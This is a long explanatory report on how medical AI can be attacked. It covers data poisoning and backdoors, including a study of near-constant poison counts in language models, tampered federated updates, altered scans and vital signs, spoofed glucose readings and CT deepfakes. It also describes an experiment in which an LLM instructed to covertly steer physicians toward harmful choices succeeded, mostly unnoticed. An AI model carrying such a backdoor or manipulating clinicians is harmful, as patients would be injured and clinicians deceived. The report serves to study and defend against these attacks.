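An attacker who has a model's files may be able to corrupt it without poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical information by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

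### Are a few hundred samples enough?

In a 2026 analysis of 41 security studies, Abtahi and three co-authors concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI whatever the size of the dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They attribute this to the model's repeated exposure to the poisoned samples during training. If the model goes through the data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples expose it to the backdoor 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean samples the dataset contains.

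The best evidence for this comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixth of the share in Alber and colleagues' experiment.

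The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

So there is good evidence that dilution offers little protection against simple backdoors. But none of these experiments was medical, and it is much easier to train a model to produce gibberish than to miss early cancers in one group of patients. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. Yifan Yang's results suggest that it might. In that study the harm grew with the proportion of poisoned examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. The number of poisoned examples rose along with the proportion, so it is unclear from the study which mattered.

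The number of images needed also depends on the trigger. Tamang needed only 47, fewer than Abtahi's lower limit, because a bright square in a fixed place is very easy for a network to learn.

The medical evidence behind Abtahi's range is thinner than the paper's summary suggests. The main table lists a clinical use for each type of AI, such as "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but its column on study conditions shows that most of the experiments used general language or image benchmarks, or simulations. Only one of the six rows mentions medical images. The row on vision transformers reading medical scans cites one study, from 2018, two years before researchers introduced vision transformers, although an appendix lists further references. The range fairly summarises what has worked in laboratories on systems of the same general kinds, but it does not measure how many samples would corrupt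 a hospital's AI.

All eight of the paper's attack scenarios are hypothetical. Abtahi and the co-authors rated their confidence in each.

| What the attacker corrupts | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia classifier, through the hospital's image archive | Medium |
| Clinical language model, through staff feedback used in training | Medium |
| Agent that schedules operating rooms | Medium |
| Pathology classifier trained across many hospitals | Medium |
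| Foundation model sold to many hospitals | Medium |
| Patient records, through hundreds of staged appointments | Low |
| Organ transplant allocation | Low |
| Allocation of ventilators and intensive care beds in a crisis | Low |

The paper reserves "high" for scenarios that relevant healthcare experiments directly support, and none of the eight scenarios qualified. "Medium" means similar studies in other fields support the scenario. The estimates that detection would take 6 to 12 months, or even years, are also expert judgement. Abtahi stresses in Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that the paper does not say anyone is attacking health systems in this way now.

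### Training across hospitals

Hospitals often can't pool their patients' records for legal reasons, and federated learning lets them train a model together anyway. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. The hospital trains the copy on its own patients and returns only the resulting changes to the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts another round. With 50 hospitals of equal weight, where $w$ is the model's parameters and $u_k$ is the update from hospital $k$, one round looks like this:

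$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} u_k$$

A single compromised hospital can therefore influence the model that all 50 use. This is also true when hospitals pool their records in one place, but federated learning gives the attacker two further advantages. The first is that nobody at the centre can look at the training images. In Abtahi's example, 250 of one hospital's 20,000 samples are poisoned. They make up 1.25% of that hospital's data but only 0.025% of the data across all 50, and the people best placed to detect them are at the same hospital as the attacker.

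The attacker's other advantage is being able to tamper with the update itself, without poisoning any images. Servers can use averaging rules that discount unusual updates. But honest hospitals treat different patients with different machines, so their updates vary too, and an attacker can keep a malicious update within the normal range. Abtahi cites research in which such attacks got past these rules, though it comes from general machine learning rather than working hospital networks. The paper's estimate that 250 samples are enough in this setting has even weaker support, because the study it cites for that number is about ordinary fine-tuning.

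### Don't developers check their data?

Developers curate their data and test their models before release, which probably stops a lot of crude poisoning. Someone looking through Tamang's 4,708 films would soon notice that some had a white square and the wrong label. But an attacker can also add a trigger to an image and keep its correct diagnosis, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, calls a "clean-label" attack. A radiologist who checked every label in such a dataset would find no mistakes. Collections of web text are too large for anyone to read more than a tiny fraction.

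Automatic checks can do better. Activation clustering, one of the methods Tamang tested, groups images that share a label by how the trained network represents them internally. X-rays that the network classifies as healthy because of a square tend to form a small, separate group. The method found at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays on average at every level of poisoning. On a set of everyday photographs with 10% poisoning, it found none of the poisoned images, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Half the images with the target label were poisoned at that level, and Tamang suspects that the software missed them because it flags only small groups. The method also needs the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished model rarely has.

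Testing before release works well against data poisoning that affects every patient, if the test covers the task the attacker chose, but it works badly against a backdoor because the tester would have to guess the trigger that activates it. Monitoring after deployment might eventually reveal a pattern in the errors, but only after patients have been exposed to them.

Further training on clean data can also help. It gradually weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but they did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive all the training companies give a chatbot before release.

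Abtahi and colleagues argue that hospitals can't avoid these risks by building their own models. Insiders can reach the training data in a hospital as easily as in a company, and the hospital's team usually has less security expertise. The team will also probably start from a foundation model that somebody else trained, and any backdoor in that model may carry over.

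## How could altered inputs delay a patient's care or change a dose?

An attacker who alters a scan, a document or the training data can harm a patient if the tool then gives a wrong output, a person or a machine acts on it, and nobody corrects it in time. The risk depends partly on what the tool does. A radiologist normally reads every X-ray, but nobody approves every dose from an automatic insulin pump.

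### When the AI misses a disease

When an altered X-ray makes the AI miss a disease, the main check is the radiologist who reads it. If the radiologist misses the disease too, the doctor who ordered the X-ray may still order a CT scan because the patient's cough hasn't gone away.

The LungIMPACT trial gives a rough idea of how much the radiologist's check helps. Woznitza and colleagues identified 22 patients with lung cancer whose X-rays the AI had classified as normal and the radiologist as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days when both had classified the X-ray as abnormal, a difference that could be due to chance. These were ordinary AI errors in a small group of patients, but a patient with an altered X-ray should also lose little time if the radiologist sees the disease and isn't swayed by the false score.

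### When a scan goes to the back of the queue

Wrongly placing a scan low in the queue can harm a patient even if the radiologist would read it perfectly, because the delay comes before anyone opens it. Suppose 60 scans are waiting, one radiologist spends five minutes on each, and the patient's scan arrived 20th. The AI should flag 12 scans as urgent, including this one, and four of the other flagged scans arrived earlier. If the radiologist reads flagged scans first, and each group in order of arrival, the patient's scan waits 20 minutes. If an altered input stops the AI from flagging it, the other 11 flagged scans and 15 earlier unflagged scans go first, and it waits 130 minutes.

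| Situation | Scans read before the patient's | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 19 that arrived earlier | 95 minutes |
| AI flags the scan | 4 flagged scans that arrived earlier | 20 minutes |
| Attacker suppresses the flag | 11 flagged scans and 15 unflagged ones that arrived earlier | 130 minutes |

The attack makes the patient wait 110 minutes longer than with a correct flag and 35 minutes longer than with no AI. The extra 35 minutes come from seven flagged scans that arrived after the patient's but went ahead of it. If another scan arrives every five minutes and the AI flags one in five, the wait grows to about 163 minutes.

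Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give equations for the average wait in a queue that keeps filling. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For one radiologist who always finishes the scan in hand, with the same average reading time $S$ for flagged and unflagged scans, the equations simplify to:

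$$W_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{\rho S}{1-\rho_f} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{unflagged}} = \frac{\rho S}{(1-\rho_f)(1-\rho)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the radiologist's time spent on all scans, and $\rho_f$ is the share spent on flagged scans. Setting $\rho_f$ to 0 in the second equation gives the wait without AI.

If reading a scan takes five minutes on average and the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, the average wait without AI is 95 minutes. If the AI flags one scan in five, flagged scans wait about 6 minutes and unflagged ones about 117. If the radiologist is busy only 80% of the time, the waits are 20 minutes without AI, 5 for flagged scans and 24 for unflagged ones. Suppressing a flag therefore delays the reading of a patient's scan by about 111 minutes in the busy department and 19 in the quieter one.

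Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had quantified how much longer patients wait when such software moves them down the queue. Their figures come from equations and simulations, which they have not yet confirmed with data from a hospital running several of these tools.

Hospitals can guard against misprioritisation by limiting how long any scan can wait. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) tested such a limit in a simulation of about a million chest X-rays, based on the workload of a Hamburg hospital. Without any attack, the AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and those X-rays moved down the queue just as they would if an attacker had suppressed their flags. The table shows how long patients with a collapsed lung waited for a report.

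| Reading order | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI prioritisation | 35.6 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI prioritisation with a waiting limit | 38.5 minutes | 979 minutes |
| Perfect AI | 30.3 minutes | 320 minutes |

AI prioritisation more than halved the average wait but lengthened the longest one by almost five hours. Moving a scan to the front after a set time, whatever the AI's score, removed most of that increase and hardly changed the average, though the longest wait was still more than 16 hours. Someone who can alter only the image can't stop a scan from being moved up this way.

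The doctor who orders a scan can also mark it as urgent. That label would help if radiologists used it as well as the AI's flag, but Baltruschat and colleagues note that such labels are often incomplete or ambiguous.

### How much time does a flag save in practice?

When an attacker suppresses a correct AI flag, the patient loses the time that flag would have saved. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared CT scans from before and after a Chicago medical centre introduced software that flags possible blood clots in the lung. For patients who had a clot, the mean time to a first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

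The researchers had to exclude 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because the recorded times put the report before the end of the scan. Their computer model predicted time savings close to the ones they observed. In the model, adding one radiologist during working hours reduced the benefit almost to zero. Staffing may help explain why earlier studies of lung clots had different results. Some found no significant change, but in one study of clots that doctors had not been looking for, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148.

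Some of the largest reported improvements are hard to attribute to prioritisation. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival and later in an order set by AI, when software also helped write the reports. The mean time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. Most of the gain probably came from faster report writing, because the time also fell by 89% for normal films, which prioritisation alone would have delayed.

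A faster report helps the patient only if the next steps also happen sooner, which they did not in the LungIMPACT trial. The evidence is better for stroke. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, describes a study of software that detects a blocked artery in the brain. With the software, the stroke team was notified 22 minutes sooner, and the time from hospital arrival to the start of the artery procedure was 23 minutes shorter. If an attacker hid the blockage from the software, a patient could lose about that much time, and possibly more if other flagged scans were read first. The review also describes a hospital system in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19 after it introduced AI.

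These hospital studies all measured the effect of a working AI. None of the researchers attacked a queue, so the effect of a suppressed flag is an inference from their results. The danger extends beyond scans. Emergency triage was among the most vulnerable scenarios when the MPIB researchers altered users' questions to language models.

### From a false glucose reading to an insulin dose

For people with type 1 diabetes, too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can make it fall far enough to kill them. Some patients use a phone app that takes readings from a glucose sensor on the body, predicts their glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead and suggests a dose. The patient can inject the dose, or the app can send it to an insulin pump.

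Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, tested what would happen if someone altered the sensor's readings on their way to the app. The attacker in their study could not change finger-prick results, or the meals and insulin doses entered by hand. The algorithm in the commercial app they took as their example is secret, so they used a published prediction model and ran it on recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes. They relied on earlier research to show that an attacker could intercept the Bluetooth signal.

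The false readings had to stay within limits that a real patient might reach. They were at least 125 mg/dL in the fasting scenario, at least 180 in the after-meal scenario, and never above 499, the highest level in the data. An attack succeeded if the model predicted high glucose when the real level was normal or low. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the six patients.

| Real glucose level | Fasting | After a meal |
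|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

The researchers suggest that some patients were harder to attack because the model had learned from a richer history of their readings, but they didn't test this explanation.

The study measured predictions and did not calculate any doses. A common way to work out a dose that corrects high glucose is:

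$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{predicted glucose} - \text{target}}{\text{fall in glucose per unit of insulin}}$$

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the target is 110. The patient's real level is 70, which is borderline low, but the altered readings make the model predict 210. The formula gives (210 − 110) / 50, or two units. That dose is enough to lower glucose by about 100 mg/dL in a patient who needs no insulin, who could lose consciousness or die.

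A patient who injects by hand can do a finger-prick test first, which would reveal the false reading. If the pump acts automatically, the patient may not get that chance. A cap on each dose wouldn't stop this error, because two units is an ordinary amount. A limit on the total dose over several hours might help if the attack continued. The patient might also feel shaky or sweaty and eat some sugar, but this is much less likely during sleep.

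Elnawawy and colleagues also reviewed 20 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list and judged that a wrong output from eight of them could be fatal to a patient. They based this on each device's purpose and did not test any of them. They say they reserved the "fatal" label for emergencies in which an expert would have no time to check the output. But one of the eight is a test that identifies where a tumour began, and doctors would usually have time to check its result.

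### Altered vital signs and laboratory results

Some risk scores in hospital record systems predict death, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or sudden deterioration. If someone alters the record so that no alert appears, a nurse may check the patient too late, which may delay treatment. A nurse who visits the bedside anyway can prevent this delay by measuring the blood pressure again or noticing that the patient looks ill. Staff can check laboratory results in the record against the laboratory's own copy.

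In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Sun, Tang and colleagues tested a neural network that predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. The network used six vital signs and 13 laboratory measurements over 48 hours, or 912 values per patient. They looked for small sets of changes that would reverse a correct prediction.

For more than half of the patients whom the model correctly expected to survive, changing about 3% of the values (27 of the 912) was enough to make it predict death. No value changed by more than 15% of its range in the data. It was harder to make the model predict survival for patients who had died, and those attacks relied most on creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and on sodium. The model may have been easier to push towards false alarms because it already gave so many, with only 41% of the patients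 it expected to die doing so.

Sun and colleagues wanted to show clinicians which measurements were worth checking again, so they did not require the altered records to be realistic. A change of 15% of the range can be large. For example, if heart rates in the data ran from 40 to 140 beats a minute, a patient's heart rate could be changed by 15 beats a minute.

An attacker has less freedom with the numbers in a record than with the pixels in an image. In the earlier example of a linear model, tiny changes to 50,176 pixels moved the score by 3.9, while changes of the same size to 912 values would move it by only 0.07. A real model with fewer inputs usually gives each one more weight, so the gap would be smaller, but the attacker still has to make fewer and larger changes.

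The changes must also make medical sense. A doctor would see no significance in a slightly darker pixel, but would suspect an emergency or a mistake if a patient's potassium level doubled in an hour. The record must be consistent too, because staff may question kidney failure listed next to perfect kidney tests, or a normal temperature next to a nurse's note about a fever. *SurvAttack* (2024), which describes an attack on models that predict how long patients will survive, calls this need for consistency a major challenge. The attacker in that study did not know how the model worked and could change only the record.

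Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, tested attacks on a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether a person will die within four years. Liu had full access to the model and used data from a large US health survey. The altered answers had to satisfy 247 rules about which values are possible and how they fit together. The simplest method succeeded 33.1% of the time, and the strongest succeeded 64.7% of the time.

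Plausibility rules therefore didn't prevent the attacks, but Liu's rules only roughly match what a clinician would believe. One requires anyone with diabetes to have raised glucose, which would exclude patients whose treatment is working. Another caps the upper blood pressure reading at 140 for people under 60, though many real patients exceed that. Rules like these may restrict an attacker more than a hospital would. But they can't check the record against the actual patient, as a nurse can.

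An attacker who can tamper with training may not need convincing false values. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor in a model that predicts death, triggered by the pattern of missing measurements. Gaps are common in medical records, so a missing test is much less suspicious than an impossible result. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack that changed the values but kept them statistically similar to the originals. The paper reports an average success rate of 97% on three kinds of model, with less than 5% of the records poisoned.

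*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a test for models that recommend sepsis treatment. The test adds random noise to a patient's creatinine results, leaves blood pressure and related measurements unchanged, and measures how far the recommended treatment moves. A sound model's recommendation should barely change. The test measures reliability under random noise, and changes chosen by an attacker would probably move the recommendation further.

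The likely harm from suppressing a sepsis alert must also be inferred. The review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study by Boussina and colleagues in which an emergency department introduced an AI alert for nurses. The in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis then fell by 1.9 percentage points. If the alert caused the whole improvement, turning it off for everyone would lead to about two more deaths per 100 patients with sepsis. The danger to one targeted patient could be much higher or lower, depending on whether staff had already recognised the sepsis.

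### Are false alarms less dangerous than missed cases?

For a single patient, a false "normal" is usually more dangerous than a false alarm, because it gives nobody a reason to check. A false alarm prompts someone to look, and radiologists in the LungIMPACT trial said they could dismiss most of the AI's false findings quickly. The glucose attack is an exception, because the false alarm leads directly to a drug that can kill, perhaps without anyone checking the alarm.

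False alarms also make other patients wait longer. In the busy department described above, if an attacker raised the share of scans that the AI flags from one in five to two in five, the average wait would rise from 6 to 8 minutes for flagged scans and from 117 to 153 minutes for unflagged ones. The delay therefore most harms patients with a serious disease that the AI has missed or was never designed to find.

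Mastrianni and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of brain scans, where the AI looked for blocked arteries but not for bleeding. When the AI was set to save the most time for patients with a blocked artery, it added less than about 15 minutes to the wait for patients with bleeding. As false alarms increased beyond that point, the added wait grew to about 50 minutes.

False alarms would probably also cause some patients to receive antibiotics and fluids they don't need, because treatment for sepsis often starts before all the test results are back. In Boussina's study, the share of patients who received the recommended set of sepsis care rose by five percentage points after the alerts began, which suggests that nurses and doctors act on them.

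False alarms can cause harm even after they stop, because staff may have learned to ignore the system (alert fatigue). Most alerts are false even without an attack. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on predicting heart problems in intensive care, cites a review of hospital warning systems which found that staff had to assess 4.9 patients for every true case of deterioration when the system used statistical or machine-learning models, compared with 7.1 for older scoring methods. An attacker who increased the number of alerts by 45%, all of them false, would cancel out that improvement.

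Woznitza and colleagues worry that readers who see too many false flags may lose trust in the AI or become less alert to disease in films it has marked as normal. In their trial, the AI produced many false findings without any attack. Reviewers examined films on which the AI and the radiologist's report had disagreed, and counted 28,133 false findings by the AI and 13,975 correct ones. These counts overstate the AI's usual error rate because the researchers selected only films with a disagreement. The trial did not measure whether radiologists began to ignore the flags, so alert fatigue caused by an attack is a plausible risk that these studies haven't tested.

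## Would a clinician notice?

The usual reassurance about a wrong AI output is that a doctor reviews it and makes the decision. Medical Economics describes this as the official view of two large US doctors' organisations. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists doctors' judgement, and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement that judgement, not replace it.

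A doctor's review protects a patient from an attack only if the doctor can tell that something is wrong, which depends on what the attacker altered. An invisible change to a chest X-ray can mislead the AI while leaving a suspicious shadow visible to the radiologist. If the attacker has erased a tumour from a CT scan, the radiologist and the AI are both working from the same false image. Advice from a language model that has been given malicious instructions can also persuade a doctor to make a harmful choice.

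### When the AI argues for a harmful choice

The most direct test of whether a clinician would notice is an experiment from October 2026, which Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries and illnesses. The physicians worked through anonymised cases with an AI assistant, making a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

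Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, without knowing that the instructions differed. The "aligned" instructions told the model to guide the physician to the correct option, and the "adversarial" instructions told it to steer the physician towards a harmful one. Experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful.

| Result | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
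|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages cover 2,485 decisions for which the model had a target. After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 51, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The remaining decisions, 15% with the aligned AI and 26% with the adversarial one, were neither correct nor harmful.

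Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Even so, 35 physicians made no harmful decisions with the adversarial AI, more than an even spread of errors would produce. Physicians made about 11 decisions each on average. If half of those were with the adversarial AI and each had a 49% chance of being harmful, only five or six physicians would have made no harmful decisions. Some physicians, or some cases, must have been harder to steer than others, for reasons other than seniority.

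Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. This matters to other patients because a doctor who suspects an attack would probably stop using the assistant and report it, whereas one who finds the advice a bit strange may just ignore it that once.

These results probably overstate how often such an attack would harm a real patient. Hudes points out in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors* that the physicians worked from written cases. They had no patient to examine, and no nurse, pharmacist or colleague to object to a dangerous order. In an intensive care unit, the patient's condition an hour later might also reveal a mistake in time to correct it.

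Both conditions involved an AI, so the experiment compares bad advice with good advice. Part of the fall in correct decisions, from 83% to 25%, may come from losing good advice. We can't tell how much worse the physicians did than they would have done without AI.

The attacker in this experiment also has a great deal of control. Whoever writes the model's standing instructions can give it a goal to pursue throughout a conversation and have it adapt its arguments to each reply. A dishonest company that builds an app on someone else's model has this control, as does anyone who can change the instructions in a hospital's software. Someone who alters a single guideline in the assistant's library normally has much less control. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, points out that the experiment shows what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to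 cause harm, and is not evidence that everyday tools are malicious.

Human review helps mainly when the doctor checks the AI's advice against a source outside the conversation, such as a printed guideline or a colleague who has not seen the advice. Asking the assistant to justify its advice is a poor check, because the instructions that shaped the advice also shape the justification.

### When only the AI is wrong

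An image classifier gives a radiologist only a score or a marked spot on the scan, with no argument to support it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) suggest in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that an expert may easily catch an attack that changes the image invisibly, because the AI's answer won't match what the expert sees.

They did not test that suggestion, and it assumes that radiologists look as carefully with AI as they would without it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence, makes this doubtful. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in a controlled experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they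 believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI.

In a test of radiologists reading mammograms, the AI's first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem trustworthy, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
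|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were misled least, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the radiologists were responding to supposed AI advice rather than a product in use. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which is a high rate. Radiologists might learn to distrust a product that failed so often, so a tool that is nearly always right could earn even more trust. An attacker who alters one patient's scan benefits from that trust, since the tool has been working properly for everyone else.

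The wrong ratings in that experiment included errors other than missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study closer to an attack that hides disease. When the AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram with cancer was clear, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The cancer's visibility on the mammogram therefore protects the patient less than it seems to, because the AI's answer affects how the radiologist searches.

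False alarms may be easier for an expert to resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (bulges that can burst). On some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

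The groups were small, but the result fits what radiologists in the LungIMPACT trial said about dismissing false findings quickly. Radiologists can check a false mark by looking at the marked spot, but to catch a false "clear" they have to search the whole image.

### Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

If the AI's answer influences how doctors examine a case, the obvious remedy is to show it to them later. Orson Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this timing in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), describes the results.

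Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to defer to it, and the effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation. Deciding first therefore seems to help. According to Xu, experienced doctors cope better because they can check the AI's reasoning against what they already know. Deciding first probably helps for a similar reason, since it gives the doctor a specific diagnosis to compare with the AI's.

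Overall, the physicians in Xu's study did much better than those in Barrit and colleagues' experiment. Their accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred more to wrong advice. The two results are compatible if ordinary mistakes are easier to resist than deliberate persuasion. Xu's AI was sometimes wrong about a skin condition, while Barrit's used a conversation to steer physicians toward a harmful choice. The medical tasks also differed, so we can't be sure that persuasion explains the different results.

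It is also unclear whether deciding first would protect a doctor from an AI that argues, because a model that sees the doctor's initial answer can aim its arguments at it. It might be safer to record the answer where the model can't read it and require the doctor to give a reason for any later change, but neither experiment tested this.

Some tools have to run before a doctor has made a judgement. Worklist prioritisation has to score a scan before anyone reads it, and a radiologist who finds a scan among the unflagged ones can guess that the AI found nothing urgent. Similarly, if an attacker suppresses an alert from a sepsis warning system, the nurse has no AI answer to compare with their own assessment.

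### When the image itself is false

A doctor who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output is still not protected if an attacker has added signs of disease to the image or erased them, because the doctor and the AI are reading the same false image. The AI may even describe that image correctly and still be wrong about the patient. If the doctor and the AI then agree, both seem more reliable than they are.

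In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) tested whether clinicians would notice tampering with CT scans of the lungs. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their software either added tumours to a healthy patient's scan or replaced a sick patient's tumours with healthy-looking tissue. It matched the changes to the surrounding anatomy and left the rest of the scan unaltered.

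Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans, spending about 10 minutes on each. The researchers had added cancer to 30 of the scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 alone, without telling the radiologists. The radiologists were right in 59 of 60 readings of the untouched scans. After learning about the attack, they examined another 20 scans for signs of tampering. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against the radiologists.

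| Alteration | Radiologists not warned | Radiologists warned |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

The averages in the paper's main text are slightly higher because they include a lung cancer AI, which Mirsky and colleagues describe as completely fooled. Their detailed counts give a somewhat lower figure for removed cancers, which unwarned radiologists missed in 81 of 90 readings (90%).

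Before the warning, the only sign of suspicion was one radiologist's remark about noise in an area where the software had removed a tumour. The radiologists thought all the added cancers needed follow-up and a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. An altered scan could therefore lead to an unnecessary operation, although a biopsy might show that there was no tumour.

The warning helped the radiologists much more with added cancers than with removed ones. They could inspect an added tumour for flaws, but a removed one left only what looked like normal lung. Even after the warning, their accuracy in detecting removals was 39%, and they called many genuine findings fake.

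The quality of the forgery matters too. In another test, the researchers pasted images of real tumours into healthy scans, which left cut airways and mismatched textures. One of the radiologists identified all 10 of these forgeries, but also labelled three of 10 genuine cancer scans as fake.

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar attack on mammograms, with a larger set of images and five breast radiologists. Their software added cancerous tissue to healthy women's images and removed it from images that showed cancer. Their diagnostic AI had correctly classified 363 of the original test images, and the alterations reversed its diagnosis for 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer reversed the diagnosis more often (95.5%) than adding it (65.5%).

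The radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each one was real. They did not make diagnoses. They then trained on 100 pairs of original and altered images, shown side by side with a third picture of the difference, and judged 440 new images. The table shows their accuracy before and after training.

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted | Genuine images recognised | All images |
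|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, then 30% | 94%, then 85% | 61%, then 58% |
| 13 years | 51%, then 65% | 65%, then 49% | 58%, then 57% |
| 12 years | 35%, then 51% | 100%, then 97% | 67%, then 75% |
| 7 years | 71%, then 70% | 94%, then 95% | 82%, then 82% |
| Less than 1 year | 44%, then 27% | 61%, then 65% | 53%, then 46% |

Zhou and colleagues consider the training promising, but only one radiologist became more accurate overall. The radiologist with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images after training but also rejected more genuine ones, so the training seems to have made this reader more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. The training was very basic and did not explain what to look for, and better teaching might do more.

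By 2026 a general-purpose chatbot could produce convincing X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues, published that March in the society's journal *Radiology*. Seventeen radiologists in six countries examined a mixture of real X-rays and ones made entirely by ChatGPT. The researchers first asked them to rate the images' technical quality, without revealing the purpose of the study, and then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

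The society reports that 41% of the radiologists spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI*, gives the count as seven of 17. The other 10 rated a set of images that included fakes without noticing them. The 41% does not measure how many fakes each of the seven spotted.

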